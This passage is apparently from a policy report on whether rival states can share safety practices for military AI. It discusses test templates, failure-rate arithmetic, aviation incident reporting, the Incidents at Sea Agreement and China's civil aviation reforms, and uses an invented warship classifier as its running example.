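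The office already had limited oversight of fast-track programmes, which let the services skip many of the usual acquisition steps. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110, and its staff worried that the services would use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests. In a December 2025 review, GAO had urged the Pentagon to involve testers in acquisition strategies from the start. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the review's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five.

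The episode shows a difficulty in sharing test governance. The legal duties of the American office barely changed, so a rival that had copied them in 2024 would have nearly the same text today. But the number of people available to carry out those duties, and their standing to argue with a general, changed within a year. A receiving state would need to know how many reviewers the process takes and how senior they must be, and the United States could share that without describing any weapons.

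Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office has also moved its annual reports, including ones that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a Pentagon identity card. A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. This is plausible, because a program can combine many small disclosures faster than an analyst can, as with the twenty hazard entries that together reveal a classifier's weak point. Critics see the move as another attempt to escape oversight, and the law still requires the office to publish the reports. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive matters more, because a government would remove the same pages to hide either its vulnerabilities or its failures.

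### Templates and contents

The Pentagon withdrew the test reports but left the guidebook online. This roughly matches the distinction between a template, which lists what a document must cover, and its contents, which describe a particular weapon. Reviewers of an AI system rely on four main documents. The table continues the invented warship example.

| Document | What the template asks for | What the completed document would reveal |
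|---|---|---|
| Test report | Version, conditions, number of trials, failures, requirements missed | Two wrong labels in 4,000 departures; 96% of sea-skimming missiles detected in time |
| Data card | Source, date and purpose of the data; examples and labels; processing; synthetic data; known limitations | Which coastal radars made the recordings; no recordings from winter |
| Model card | Type of model, intended use, known shortcomings | How the classifier works; that the navy trusts it only in the Baltic |
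| Safety case | Claim, argument, evidence, assumptions | That the claim depends on officers vetoing nine wrong launches in ten |

Data cards and model cards are short summaries that developers write for people who did not build the system. The Department of Defense recommends both. A tester who reads that a navy filled gaps in its data with simulated flights knows to check whether the simulation resembles real traffic. The department also treats a detailed model card as a sign that a contractor works carefully. That may be true while the cards are voluntary, but a contractor who must submit one can fill it with vague sentences.

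A safety case is a more structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. For the warship, the main claim might be that version 4.3 in automatic mode is acceptably unlikely to shoot down an airliner in the Baltic. The argument would address the hazards in the log, and the evidence would include the replayed departures, the infrared camera's independent check and the exercises in which officers practised their vetoes. American safety officials will use documents of this kind, together with developmental test results, to decide whether service members may operate an AI system in tests. The department also suggests using such documents to work out which failures the tests should look for.

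A blank safety case is a one-sentence template: *this version*, used *in this way*, is unlikely to cause *this accident*, because of *this evidence*, provided that *these assumptions* hold. Sharing it reveals nothing, but it can still improve a programme, mainly by making engineers state their assumptions. An engineer who has to write down that officers will veto nine wrong launches in ten may notice that nobody has measured the veto rate, and a reviewer can then demand the measurement. The template does not explain how to stage a convincing missile attack for the officers to respond to. A weak safety case can also look as complete as a strong one, as the Nimrod aircraft's did.

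The department warns that even its requests for proposals, which invite companies to bid before any testing begins, can reveal gaps in its AI systems and what it wants those systems to do. It suggests publishing general requirements, giving more detail at invitation-only meetings and keeping the rest classified. An exchange with a rival could be layered in the same way, with blank templates for everyone and examples stripped of sensitive details for a smaller group.

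### The 22 practices of December 2024

CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) reports that in December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion and revision, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on a white paper with 22 practices for testing military AI. They met in an academic Track 2 dialogue, and their agreement binds no government. Earlier meetings included former officials and academics with backgrounds in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, computer science, business and law, as well as an international delegation with members from Russia and elsewhere.

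The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), covers the whole life of a system. Its hazard provisions apply whenever a military moves an AI system into a new operational context or the environment changes significantly. Before deployment, the plans should set out a rigorous process to identify, analyse and remedy hazards. They should also specify how units may update models in the field and who is responsible for the updates.

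Planners should identify potentially catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command and control, and explain how they would prevent, detect and correct them. They should also use red teams, groups that attack a system's design and the assumptions behind it, to find unexpected errors before deployment. Testing should continue until a system is retired, with a new round before each redeployment to a different operational environment. The experts accept that these later rounds may be narrower than the tests before first use. This leaves the same gap as the American guidebook, because a navy could call almost any short check a retest.

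The experts pay special attention to systems that keep learning in service, because these can enter untested states and give attackers a way to corrupt them. They also want testers to find out whether human operators can supervise a system under operational conditions, the point on which the warship's risk estimate was weakest. None of the practices names an official who can stop a release or requires reviewers to be independent of the programme. These omissions are unsurprising in a text that had to suit four very different military bureaucracies, but the other practices have little force without such an official and independent reviewers.

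The experts ask states to publish some of their own procedures "where possible given national security considerations". The list contains:

- documentation standards, policy and doctrine for the design of AI-enabled military systems;
- the criteria for deciding how rigorously to test safety-critical components and which measures to apply to them;
- the criteria for judging how severe a potential AI accident would be;
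- the standards and procedures for legal review;
- the processes for including AI risk in assessments of whole systems and groups of connected systems.

Almost everything on the list is a template or a criterion, and the request does not cover test results. The United States would give up little by complying, because MIL-STD-882E, which is public, already contains a severity scale and an index of how much testing software needs, although neither was designed for trained models. The request would matter more for states that publish less. A separate practice on standards for investigating serious incidents allows classified information to be protected.

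The strictest practice covers weapons and critical decision-support systems that include generative AI, the kind of model behind chatbots. Testers must ensure that the AI's errors stay within "negligible limits", and those limits must be clearly specified. To apply this rigorously, a state needs to set a numerical limit and know how much testing it would take to show that the system meets it.

### What 299 clean trials show

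The simplest calculation assumes that a system either fails or passes each trial, that the trials are independent and that it passes them all. If the true chance of failure on each trial is p, the chance of passing n trials in a row is

(1 − p) × (1 − p) × ... = (1 − p)ⁿ.

A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p asks for enough trials that a system failing at that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. This means setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n, which gives

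n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to the next whole trial. For a failure rate of 1%, ln(0.05) is −2.9957 and ln(0.99) is −0.01005, so n comes to 298.07 and the tester needs 299 trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a rare failure occurs below a given rate takes about three divided by that rate in trials, all without a failure, so a limit ten times lower needs about ten times as many trials. A limit of one failure in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials. A navy can replay 2,995 recordings through the software overnight, but it cannot fire 2,995 missiles or stage 2,995 attacks for its officers, so the limits it can prove for the whole ship will be much looser than those for the software.

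The formula relating the number of trials to the failure rate is harmless to share. It is strictly a technique, since it measures failure, but it follows from elementary probability and contains no facts about any weapon. A state that disclosed how many trials it requires would reveal roughly what failure rate it tolerates, which might interest an adversary a little, but far less than knowing which trials the system failed.

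Some rules about using the formula are also harmless to share, and they help prevent misleading results. The tester must fix the number of trials in advance. If the plan allows one failure, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 473 trials instead of 299, so a team that sees a failure on trial 200 cannot excuse it and stop at 299. Testers must also record every attempt. Suppose a developer submits five versions of a classifier, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and each is tested on 299 fresh recordings. Any one version has about a 5% chance of a clean run, but the chance that at least one of the five passes is about 22%. A reviewer who sees only the successful report would have no reason to doubt it. Recording every attempt is purely a matter of procedure, so a military could adopt the rule without new engineering.

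The calculation is much less useful if the trials do not resemble real use. Suppose that one in fifty airliners the warship meets is climbing from a coastal airport with a dead transponder, and that the classifier labels half of these as hostile and every other aircraft correctly. Its true failure rate is 1/50 × 1/2, or 1%. If testers draw 299 recordings in the same proportions as real traffic, this classifier passes about 5% of the time. If these airliners make up only one recording in 500, because the navy collected most of its data far from land, the failure rate in the test falls to 0.1% and the classifier passes about 74% of the time. If the recordings include none of them, it always passes. In all three cases, testers could do the arithmetic correctly and would report a pass with 95% confidence.

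Testers need to know which conditions matter, which is difficult with trained models. Engineers who test aircraft know from physics that behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, so they test there. The Department of Defense points out that no comparable theory predicts where a machine-learning model will suddenly go wrong. Its failures may be scattered between the test points. Ordinary statistical designs assume that performance changes smoothly between those points, so they tend to make such a model look more predictable than it is.

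The department recommends searching for the worst cases separately, using the result of each test to choose the next one. The search needs a simulator that officials have accredited. A simulator validated for older software may not be good enough, because a trained model can react to details of the simulated radar picture that people and conventional programs ignore. Testers also generally lack measures of how well their data match the system's operating conditions, so early in a programme they will probably have to rely on expert judgement.

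War makes the sampling problem worse. According to the 22 practices, test data should be as close as possible to operational conditions, but an adversary may prevent a military from collecting such data, and testers may have to use synthetic data instead. An enemy may also deliberately create the conditions in which a classifier fails, and its failure rate in ordinary traffic is then of little use to the crew.

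A sender could narrow the gap by sending the formula with a list of conditions that every test must include, such as dead transponders, coastal departures, winter weather and recordings from more than a handful of flights. A team with no experience of trained models would gain more from that list than from the number 299. But like the stripped hazard entry, the list would give clues about the sender's past faults.

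## Incident reporting and investigation

Testers can anticipate some of the conditions on such a list, but others are discovered only in service, when a crew sees the system do something that did not come up in testing. Other crews benefit only if the first crew reports the event, someone works out why it happened, and a warning reaches everyone who runs a similar system. Civil aviation calls such an event an incident if it affected safety, or could have, but did not result in an accident.

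### From a pilot's report to a warning

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia through cloud. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators discovered that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

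The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, decided to create an incident reporting system. But the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, and it recognised that this would discourage people from confiding in it, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The FAA therefore paid for the system and asked NASA, which does not police pilots, to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

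NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System handles a report. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes an event online or on a paper form. Within five working days, two analysts read the report and decide how urgent it is. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation with the authority to fix it. They combine reports of the same event into one record and may call the reporter to clarify details. If a report deserves closer study, they describe the event in a fixed vocabulary, so that others can search for it, and add the record to a public database. Under 20% of reports receive this treatment, according to the FAA's *Business Rules* for the data. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and destroys the original report.

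The strip is the reporter's proof of filing, and it has legal value. If the reporter broke a rule, the FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, accident or evidence of incompetence;
- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within ten days.

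The FAA may not ask NASA for anything that would identify the people involved. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA forwards reports of accidents to the national accident investigators and those of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice.

NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. A 2023 alert concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait to proceed. FAA staff found that the pilots' and controllers' charts gave different directions for it, and they arranged a correction. The correction needed someone to notice the mismatch and staff willing to act on the report, but it needed no new engineering.

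A navy could copy all of these steps for crews who see a classifier go wrong. It would need analysts who can recognise a hazard from a few paragraphs. NASA's analysts have more than 600 years of combined aviation experience. The navy would also need somebody outside the chain of command to keep the names of the people who file reports. That may be harder to arrange, because an admiral can order most people in a navy to hand over those names.

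### What the number of reports shows

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. NASA counts over 2.3 million reports and over 8,150 alerts since 1976. Few reports lead directly to an alert. From 2014 to 2023, NASA received about 928,000 reports and issued 1,556 alerts, roughly one for every 600 reports. A quarter of those alerts concerned airport conditions.

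These totals are a poor measure of how safe flying is. Reporting is voluntary, and NASA does not verify the reports, as NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns its users. The number of reports depends both on how many incidents happen and on how many people report them. Intake fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's airline fleet, but that drop does not show that the remaining flights became safer.

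A navy's crews might see 200 wrong labels in one year and 150 in the next. If they come to trust the reporting system and the share they report rises from 10% to 20%, the navy receives 20 reports in the first year and 30 in the second, even though there were fewer wrong labels. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* therefore advises caution with claims based only on how common a type of report is. A review of a similar programme for business aviation, ACSF (2026), concludes that such data can direct attention to where risk is concentrated but cannot yet measure how much the risk has changed.

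NASA also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented. Specific changes that the reports contributed to are better evidence, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight.

### Accident investigation under Annex 13

When an airliner crashes abroad, several states need the evidence, and some of them may be on bad terms. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets out a procedure for investigating such accidents in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil flying. The state where the accident happened must investigate and promptly notify the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the airline's state if that is different. Each of these states may send a representative to take part. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident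 investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that a state whose citizens died may send an expert to visit the scene and see the facts that the investigating state has released.

The first notice contains basic facts such as the type of aircraft, the time and place, the dead and injured, the damage and any dangerous goods on board. The investigating state must not delay it because some details are missing. IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the airlines' trade association, gives the later deadlines. After an accident that attracts wide attention, investigators should publish the established facts within 30 days. They send a draft of the final report to the participating states, which have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. Investigators should append any comments they reject to the final report. They should publish it within a year if possible, or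 release a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

Annex 13 also protects the people who give evidence. The sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, the investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator, and its work must stay separate from any proceedings over blame. Investigators may not release witness statements, cockpit recordings or their own working opinions for other purposes, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to this and future investigations. ICAO recommends that states agree on limits to disclosure before they exchange information. Rival militaries could adopt that recommendation almost unchanged, since they would need to trust each other only in the particular case.

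Military aircraft are outside the system, because the Chicago Convention applies only to civil aircraft. Annex 13 will cover some remotely piloted aircraft from 26 November 2026, but only those certified or authorised under ICAO's civil rules. The system does cover an airliner shot down by a warship. If the wreckage fell in international waters, the state where the airliner was registered would investigate, and the navy's government would have to supply all relevant information on request, presumably including what the warship's classifier did. But a government that considered the classifier secret could refuse, and the investigators could not compel it to comply.

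### Privileged findings in military investigations

After a military accident, a witness who fears punishment may say little, but courts, commanders and bereaved families want to know who was at fault. American armed services therefore hold two investigations, as the U.S. Air Force's *Participation in Military or Civil Aircraft or Space Safety Investigations* (2019) describes. The safety investigation is meant only to find ways to prevent a repeat, and its board may promise witnesses that nobody will use their testimony for anything else. Legal investigators may question witnesses under oath, with lawyers present, and prosecutors can generally use the testimony. The Air Force may release the legal report to the public.

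Under *DAFI91-204* (2021), the U.S. Air Force's instruction on safety investigations, investigators may offer confidentiality only to a witness who has shown reluctance to speak without it. Board members sign non-disclosure agreements and may not release information outside safety channels except as the instruction allows. People involved in the accident and their immediate supervisors may not sit on the interim board that gathers the first evidence. If investigators discover an urgent danger, they must immediately tell the commander who appointed them, even if the danger is unrelated to the accident. Commanders may not use a safety report to decide whether to open a legal investigation, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021).

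US military safety boards are less independent than Annex 13 requires of civil investigators, because they work solely for the commander who convened them. Confidentiality partly compensates for this. The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege* recounts that the US Supreme Court recognised this confidentiality as a legal privilege in 1984. Courts have protected the investigators' analysis, including causes and recommendations, because releasing it could make investigators less candid, but they have not given plain factual findings the same protection.

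This division complicates an exchange with a rival. The rival's safety staff would learn most from the causes and recommendations, but these are privileged and, according to Kirtland Air Force Base, available only on a need-to-know basis within the Defense Department. Even Air Force mechanics have had trouble getting them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the service began to show mechanics the full findings, after training and a signed non-disclosure agreement, because ground accidents were increasing. If the Air Force handed its reports to a rival, it would break its promise to witnesses, and future witnesses would have less reason to talk. An exchange could instead use lessons that safety staff rewrite in general terms, without testimony.

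### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Rival armed forces have reviewed incidents together before. In 1968 the United States proposed talks with the Soviet Union about dangerous encounters between their navies, and the Soviets accepted in 1970. The negotiations took only two nine-day sessions. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this to the talks being practical and to naval staffs conducting them away from political attention. The US Navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

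Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, summarises its rules of conduct. Ships must stay well clear of each other to avoid collisions, must not hinder the other side's formations, and must avoid manoeuvres in busy shipping lanes. The Federation of American Scientists describes three procedures that support the rules:

- each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft;
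- the sides pass information about incidents through the naval attachés in their capitals;
- they meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

The agreement set up a committee, whose first meeting led to a 1973 protocol in which both sides also promised not to simulate attacks on each other's nonmilitary ships.

The annual review went ahead in 1980 despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and alleged violations at sea. Four months after the invasion, the American landing ship *Harlan County* went to observe Soviet naval exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) reports in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the United States alleged six violations between 11 and 18 April and two more later that month. Navy officials protested to the Soviet attaché in Washington, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, due in Moscow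 on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that a delay might let the Soviet side claim that the United States had breached the agreement, and that the review was the place to seek redress. The Americans attended but declined the lavish social programme, while their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The best evidence of the agreement's effect comes from John Lehman, the US Navy secretary in 1983. He told reporters that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The US Navy had also changed its own procedures after the Soviets complained about how American aircraft approached their bombers. Lehman served in an administration with little sympathy for Moscow, so his praise carries some weight. But his navy was a party to the agreement, and he gave no counts of incidents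 before and after. In the *Harlan County* case, eight years into the agreement, the rules did not prevent a cluster of alleged violations in a single month. The case is better evidence that the channel kept working in a crisis than that incidents became rarer.

Other governments evidently thought the arrangement worth copying. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such agreements with Moscow. According to the Federation of American Scientists, China and the United States agreed on a consultation mechanism for military maritime safety in 1998.

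All of these arrangements concern encounters between forces, which is partly why the reviews could discuss single cases in detail. Both crews had seen the same near-collision, so describing it revealed little. Each side also had a grievance and wanted the other to change its behaviour. If a classifier mislabels an airliner in its own navy's home waters, the rival has seen nothing and has no complaint to make. The agreement is therefore no evidence that rivals will disclose accidents inside their own forces.

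### What an AI incident report must contain

The experts behind the 22 practices of 2024 also considered investigations. In *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, they ask governments and international agencies to consider standards for "high consequence incidents" during exercises or operations. The standards might settle:

- which types and severities of incident require an investigation, and whether it may extend beyond national jurisdiction;
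- how investigators get access to classified information and what they may publish;
- how to correct the fault;
- how much to disclose about the incident, the investigation and the remedy.

These are the right questions, but the experts leave the answers to governments and propose no protection for people who report. The words "high consequence" could also exclude the most instructive cases. For example, the flight whose report could have saved TWA 514 landed safely. Annex 13 handles this better. It defines a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, differing from an accident only in its result, and requires states to investigate serious incidents involving all but the lightest aircraft.

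Suppose the warship from the earlier examples, now running version 4.3 of its classifier, is patrolling the Baltic under low cloud. An airliner with a dead transponder climbs out of a coastal airport, and the classifier labels it hostile. The ship can fire only if its infrared camera confirms the label, but the camera shows only cloud. The software treats the missing image as confirmation and starts the launch countdown. The officer hears the airliner's pilot on the radio and vetoes the launch with two seconds left.

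A useful report needs at least five fields.

| Field | Entry | Value for prevention | Value to an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Low cloud; climbing airliner; dead transponder | Other crews can avoid the situation and testers can recreate it | Cloud blinds the ship's second sensor |
| System behaviour | Hostile label; missing picture counted as agreement; countdown began | Testers know which failure to look for | What it takes to make the ship start firing |
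| Operator action | Veto after a radio call, two seconds before launch | The crew needed information from outside the system | A false radio call might delay a launch against a real missile |
| Cause | Software did not distinguish "no picture" from "agrees" | Engineers can look for the same mistake in other weapons | How to provoke a false launch, until every ship has the fix |
| Fix | A missing picture now blocks automatic firing | Others can copy a remedy | In cloud, the ship cannot fire automatically |

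As in the hazard log, only the field names are purely about process. The cause would help a rival most, since its engineers could check any weapon with two sensors for the same mistake without knowing anything about this ship. It also stops being dangerous to share once every ship has the fix. The fix remains sensitive while it is in use, because an attacker who knew about it would know to approach in cloud. Operator action may stay sensitive even longer, because crews' habits change more slowly than software.

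A sender could therefore share one sentence saying that the software treated a missing reading from a second sensor as agreement. The sentence would leave out the weather, the officer's timing, the replacement rule and the classifier's wrong label. The wrong label is harder to explain. Engineers may find only that similar tracks were rare in the training data, and they would have to retrain the model and replay the event to see whether the error disappears.

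Investigators need a copy of the exact software version and a record of what the ship's sensors received, the classifier's scores and what the officer saw. A navy that retrains its model every month and overwrites the old one could lose the evidence before the investigators arrive. A rule to preserve the software version after any incident covers only process and would be safe to share.

### Formats, statistics and single cases

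The reporting format is the easiest thing to exchange. It would include the blank fields, event categories, filing deadline and rules that protect reporters. In civil aviation, after an investigation, states send ICAO a record that IATA summarises in seven coded items: the class of event, date, place, aircraft model, phase of flight, category and type of event. A military version could drop the date, place and model, and add whether a person was able to intervene. Without shared categories, one navy might record a near miss where another would record a routine software fault, and any figures they later exchanged would mean little.

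Standards for incident reports are among the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues rated as low-risk, but that rating fits a blank form much better than a completed one. The value of a blank form depends on what the receiver already has. RAND cited three Chinese AI regulations for their incident reporting, all of which govern online services: recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a company that finds illegal content in its system's output to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The report goes to officials who can punish the company, an arrangement the FAA avoided in 1976. Chinese officials are therefore familiar with compulsory reporting by companies, but these rules do not show whether a Chinese sailor could safely report a faulty weapon.

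Aggregate statistics seem like a natural compromise, but it is hard to make them useful without revealing how much a weapon is used. Suppose a navy reports six false hostile labels in one year and twelve in the next. If its ships spent 200 hours in automatic mode in the first year and 600 in the second, the rate fell from three per 100 hours to two. Readers need the hours to see the improvement, but the hours also reveal how heavily the navy relies on automatic fire. The navy could show the trend without the hours by publishing an index, with the first year set at 100 and the second at 67. However, a rival could not check the index, and with so few events the change might be due to chance. Raw counts would be worse, because a state that encouraged its crews to report would seem to have the most dangerous weapons.

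Readers learn the most from reports of single incidents, but these are also the hardest to anonymize. NASA can hide a pilot among the thousands of people who file safety reports each month. A navy with four ships of one type and two incidents a year cannot hide a ship this way. If a report mentions an airport, a rival that tracks the ships may work out which one was nearby that day. The navy could delay its reports by several years or pool them with those of other states, but a delayed warning may arrive after the rival has had the same accident.

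Individual incidents are easiest to discuss when the rival has already seen them. If an autonomous drone flies dangerously close to a foreign frigate, the frigate's crew know the conditions and the drone's behaviour, often better than its owner does. At a review like those under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the owner could confirm that the manoeuvre was unintended and say that it had changed the software, without explaining how. The crew could check the claim the next time they met the drone. The US Navy gave a similar answer when it changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. An official US–China channel for AI incidents could start with incidents like these.

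## How Chinese civil aviation took up foreign safety rules

A channel for discussing incidents prevents accidents only if the people who receive the information change how they work. Chinese airlines did change, and went from being among the most dangerous in the world in the early 1990s to among the safest by the late 2000s. Over that period, China's regulator adopted rules and methods from the United States, which later came to treat China as its main strategic competitor. The case offers evidence on whether rival states can share safety practices, and on how much engineering they have to share as well.

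### Accident rates before and after the reforms

According to the Los Angeles Times' *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety* (1993), five crashes killed 310 people in China in the second half of 1992, slightly more than a fifth of the world's deaths in civil air crashes. In June 1994 a Tupolev airliner crashed minutes after leaving Xian, killing all 160 people on board. Officials first blamed an exploding engine, but six months later they charged five mechanics with wrongly reconnecting part of the autopilot.

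Deaths alone do not give a rate, because they also depend on how much people fly. *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record* (Pasztor, 2007), a Wall Street Journal article, reported Boeing's calculation that the overall accident rate of Chinese airlines had improved roughly tenfold since the mid-1990s. It does not say whether Boeing counted accidents per flight or per hour. Two later works, Fuller's *China's Air Safety Overhaul*, an essay for a New York University institute, and Yasuda's academic article *Explaining Policy Failure in China*, cite Pasztor for the improvement, so they do not confirm it independently.

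Pasztor also reported that Chinese jetliners had flown more than 8.5 million hours without a crash since November 2004, and called this statistically the best performance in the world over those three years. Three years are too few to support that claim. By the same arithmetic as for the warship's clean trials, 8.5 million hours without a crash rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates worse than about one crash in 2.8 million hours. American airlines at the time had about one fatal accident in 4.5 million departures, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007), or one in 9 million hours if an average flight lasts two hours. The Chinese record was therefore compatible with a crash rate three times as high as the American one. Pasztor also began his count just after a crash, which would make any airline industry look safer than it is.

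Later figures are more convincing. China's State Council reports 89.43 million flight hours in ten years of safe operation to the end of 2020. If that means no crashes, the true rate was probably below one in 30 million hours. A Henan Airlines crash killed 44 people in August 2010, just before this period, and a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed with 132 people on board in March 2022. Even if both crashes are counted against those hours, the rate is about two in 90 million. The regulator supplied the hours and has an interest in the result, but it could hardly hide the loss of an airliner. *China turned around its air safety record, but how safe is it?*, a South China Morning Post article from April 2022, cites ICAO data showing that the accident rate of large commercial aircraft in China was far below the global rate from 2008 to 2021.

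### What the Americans provided

Kraus (2010), in *Celebrating a History of Excellence*, a history by the FAA's historian, traces the cooperation back to 1982, when the FAA gave a delegation from the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) a five-week course on how it decides that aircraft are airworthy. In 1986 the two agencies signed an agreement on technical cooperation, to which they added annexes on inspections at a Shanghai factory that assembled American MD-80 airliners, training in airworthiness and air traffic control, and the evaluation of flight simulators. They extended the agreement in January 1991, less than two years after the Tiananmen killings had damaged relations between their governments. The FAA opened an office in Beijing in 1993.

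China also reorganised its regulator, the CAAC, on the model of the FAA. Zhang (2007) notes in *Aviation Policy and Performance in China* that early reforms separated civil aviation from the air force. But the CAAC still ran the airline service it was supposed to regulate. Between 1987 and 1991 it handed daily operations to six airlines and became mainly a regulator, setting technical standards, licensing operators and monitoring safety. By 1994 China had 40 airlines, more than its airports and controllers could comfortably handle.

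A week after the Xian crash, Boeing began offering free safety-management courses to hundreds of Chinese controllers and airline staff, and free simulator time to pilots. It worried that more accidents would hurt its sales. Boeing, and later the FAA, then helped China rewrite its aviation regulations. Chet Ekstrand, a Boeing safety expert who worked on the project, told Pasztor that his team advocated solutions but never handed Chinese officials a finished plan, and gave them time to weigh alternatives and reach their own conclusions.

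The help became more hands-on over time. Under a programme that began in 2004, Chinese managers spent about three months in the United States, partly with airlines and manufacturers. In 2007 the FAA stationed a test pilot, three engineers and a manufacturing inspector in Shanghai and Beijing. They watched tests, commented on test plans and mentored the Chinese officials who were certifying a new regional jet, the ARJ-21.

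| Transfer | Process | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten regulations | Who needs a licence, who inspects, what crews and airlines must do | Boeing and FAA staff who discussed the alternatives |
| Training of airworthiness inspectors | What to check and who signs | Inspectors' own methods for judging an aircraft |
| Evaluation of simulators | The regulator approves a simulator before crews train on it | Simulators, instructors and the makers' data on how each aircraft flies |
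| Maintenance rules | Who repairs, who checks and what they record | Manufacturers' manuals and foreign trainers for mechanics |
| Certification of the ARJ-21 | Which tests the maker must pass, and in what order | Resident engineers and a test pilot |

The right-hand column contains most of what a military would withhold. The Xian mechanics would not have learned how to connect the autopilot from a rule that they must record repairs, though someone might have caught the mistake if a rule had required a second person to check their work. The manual that shows the correct connection is technique, and an airline gets one when it buys the aircraft.

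Some of the help also made Chinese industry more capable. Harbin Aircraft Manufacturing applied in 1992 for American certification of its small Y-12 airliner and modified the aircraft to meet FAA requirements. The FAA certified it in 1995, which allowed exports to the United States. The requirements were public, but meeting them presumably taught Harbin something about building aircraft. The United States tolerated this in a civil industry from which it also hoped to profit. When the 2004 programme began, an American transport official said it would raise Chinese awareness of American technology.

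The arrangement required legal agreement as well as technical work. In 2008 the United States began to require states that received FAA technical assistance to indemnify it against any resulting claims. China and the United States took until May 2010 to agree on the wording of an annex and sign it, and in the meantime the FAA cancelled a workshop for Chinese managers.

### Audits by outsiders

Foreign inspectors gave China a reason to apply its new rules. In 1992, the FAA started to assess whether other countries' regulators met ICAO standards, according to the trade publication FlightGlobal. If a regulator fails, that country's airlines cannot add routes to the United States. Pasztor reports that Chinese officials knew about the assessments and were eager to avoid restrictions on their flights.

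ICAO won a mandate for its own audits in 1998. Its auditors examine the state rather than the airline. They check whether the regulator has enough legal power and enough qualified inspectors, and whether it makes airlines correct the faults that inspectors find. China separately allowed IATA, the airlines' trade association, to audit every Chinese airline and eventually release the findings, partly because of a crash in November 2004 in which a Bombardier jet took off with ice on its wings and 54 people died. IATA (2007) told an audience in Beijing that China's safety results had gone from poor in the 1990s to some of the best in the world, with no accidents in 2006.

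Most questions in a state audit concern process, and a navy could answer similar ones without describing a weapon. However, passing such an audit does not guarantee safe flying. In March 1997 a joint American and Chinese review found that the CAAC met international standards for safety oversight but would need more resources to keep up with its airlines' growth. Five years later, a disoriented Air China crew flew a Boeing 767 into a hillside near Busan, South Korea, killing 129 people.

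### The four parts of a safety management system

ICAO now also expects airlines to examine their own safety. Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, which took effect in 2013, requires them to have a safety management system, a standing set of arrangements for finding hazards, controlling risk and checking that the controls work. The table applies the system's four parts to the warship whose classifier may mistake an airliner for an enemy aircraft.

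| Part | What an airline must do | Equivalent for the warship's navy | What the navy must find for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy and objectives | Name an executive who answers for safety; appoint safety staff; plan for emergencies | Name an admiral who answers for the classifier's mistakes | An admiral who is willing to delay a deployment |
| Safety risk management | Identify hazards; assess and reduce the risks | Keep a hazard log | Engineers who know how classifiers fail |
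| Safety assurance | Measure whether the controls work; manage changes; improve the system | Track wrong labels; retest after retraining | Recorders, and tests that resemble real traffic |
| Safety promotion | Train staff and pass on lessons | Teach crews what the classifier gets wrong | Instructors who have seen it go wrong |

The middle columns, like a blank hazard log, contain nothing secret. The last column shows where Chinese airlines had help that a rival navy would not get.

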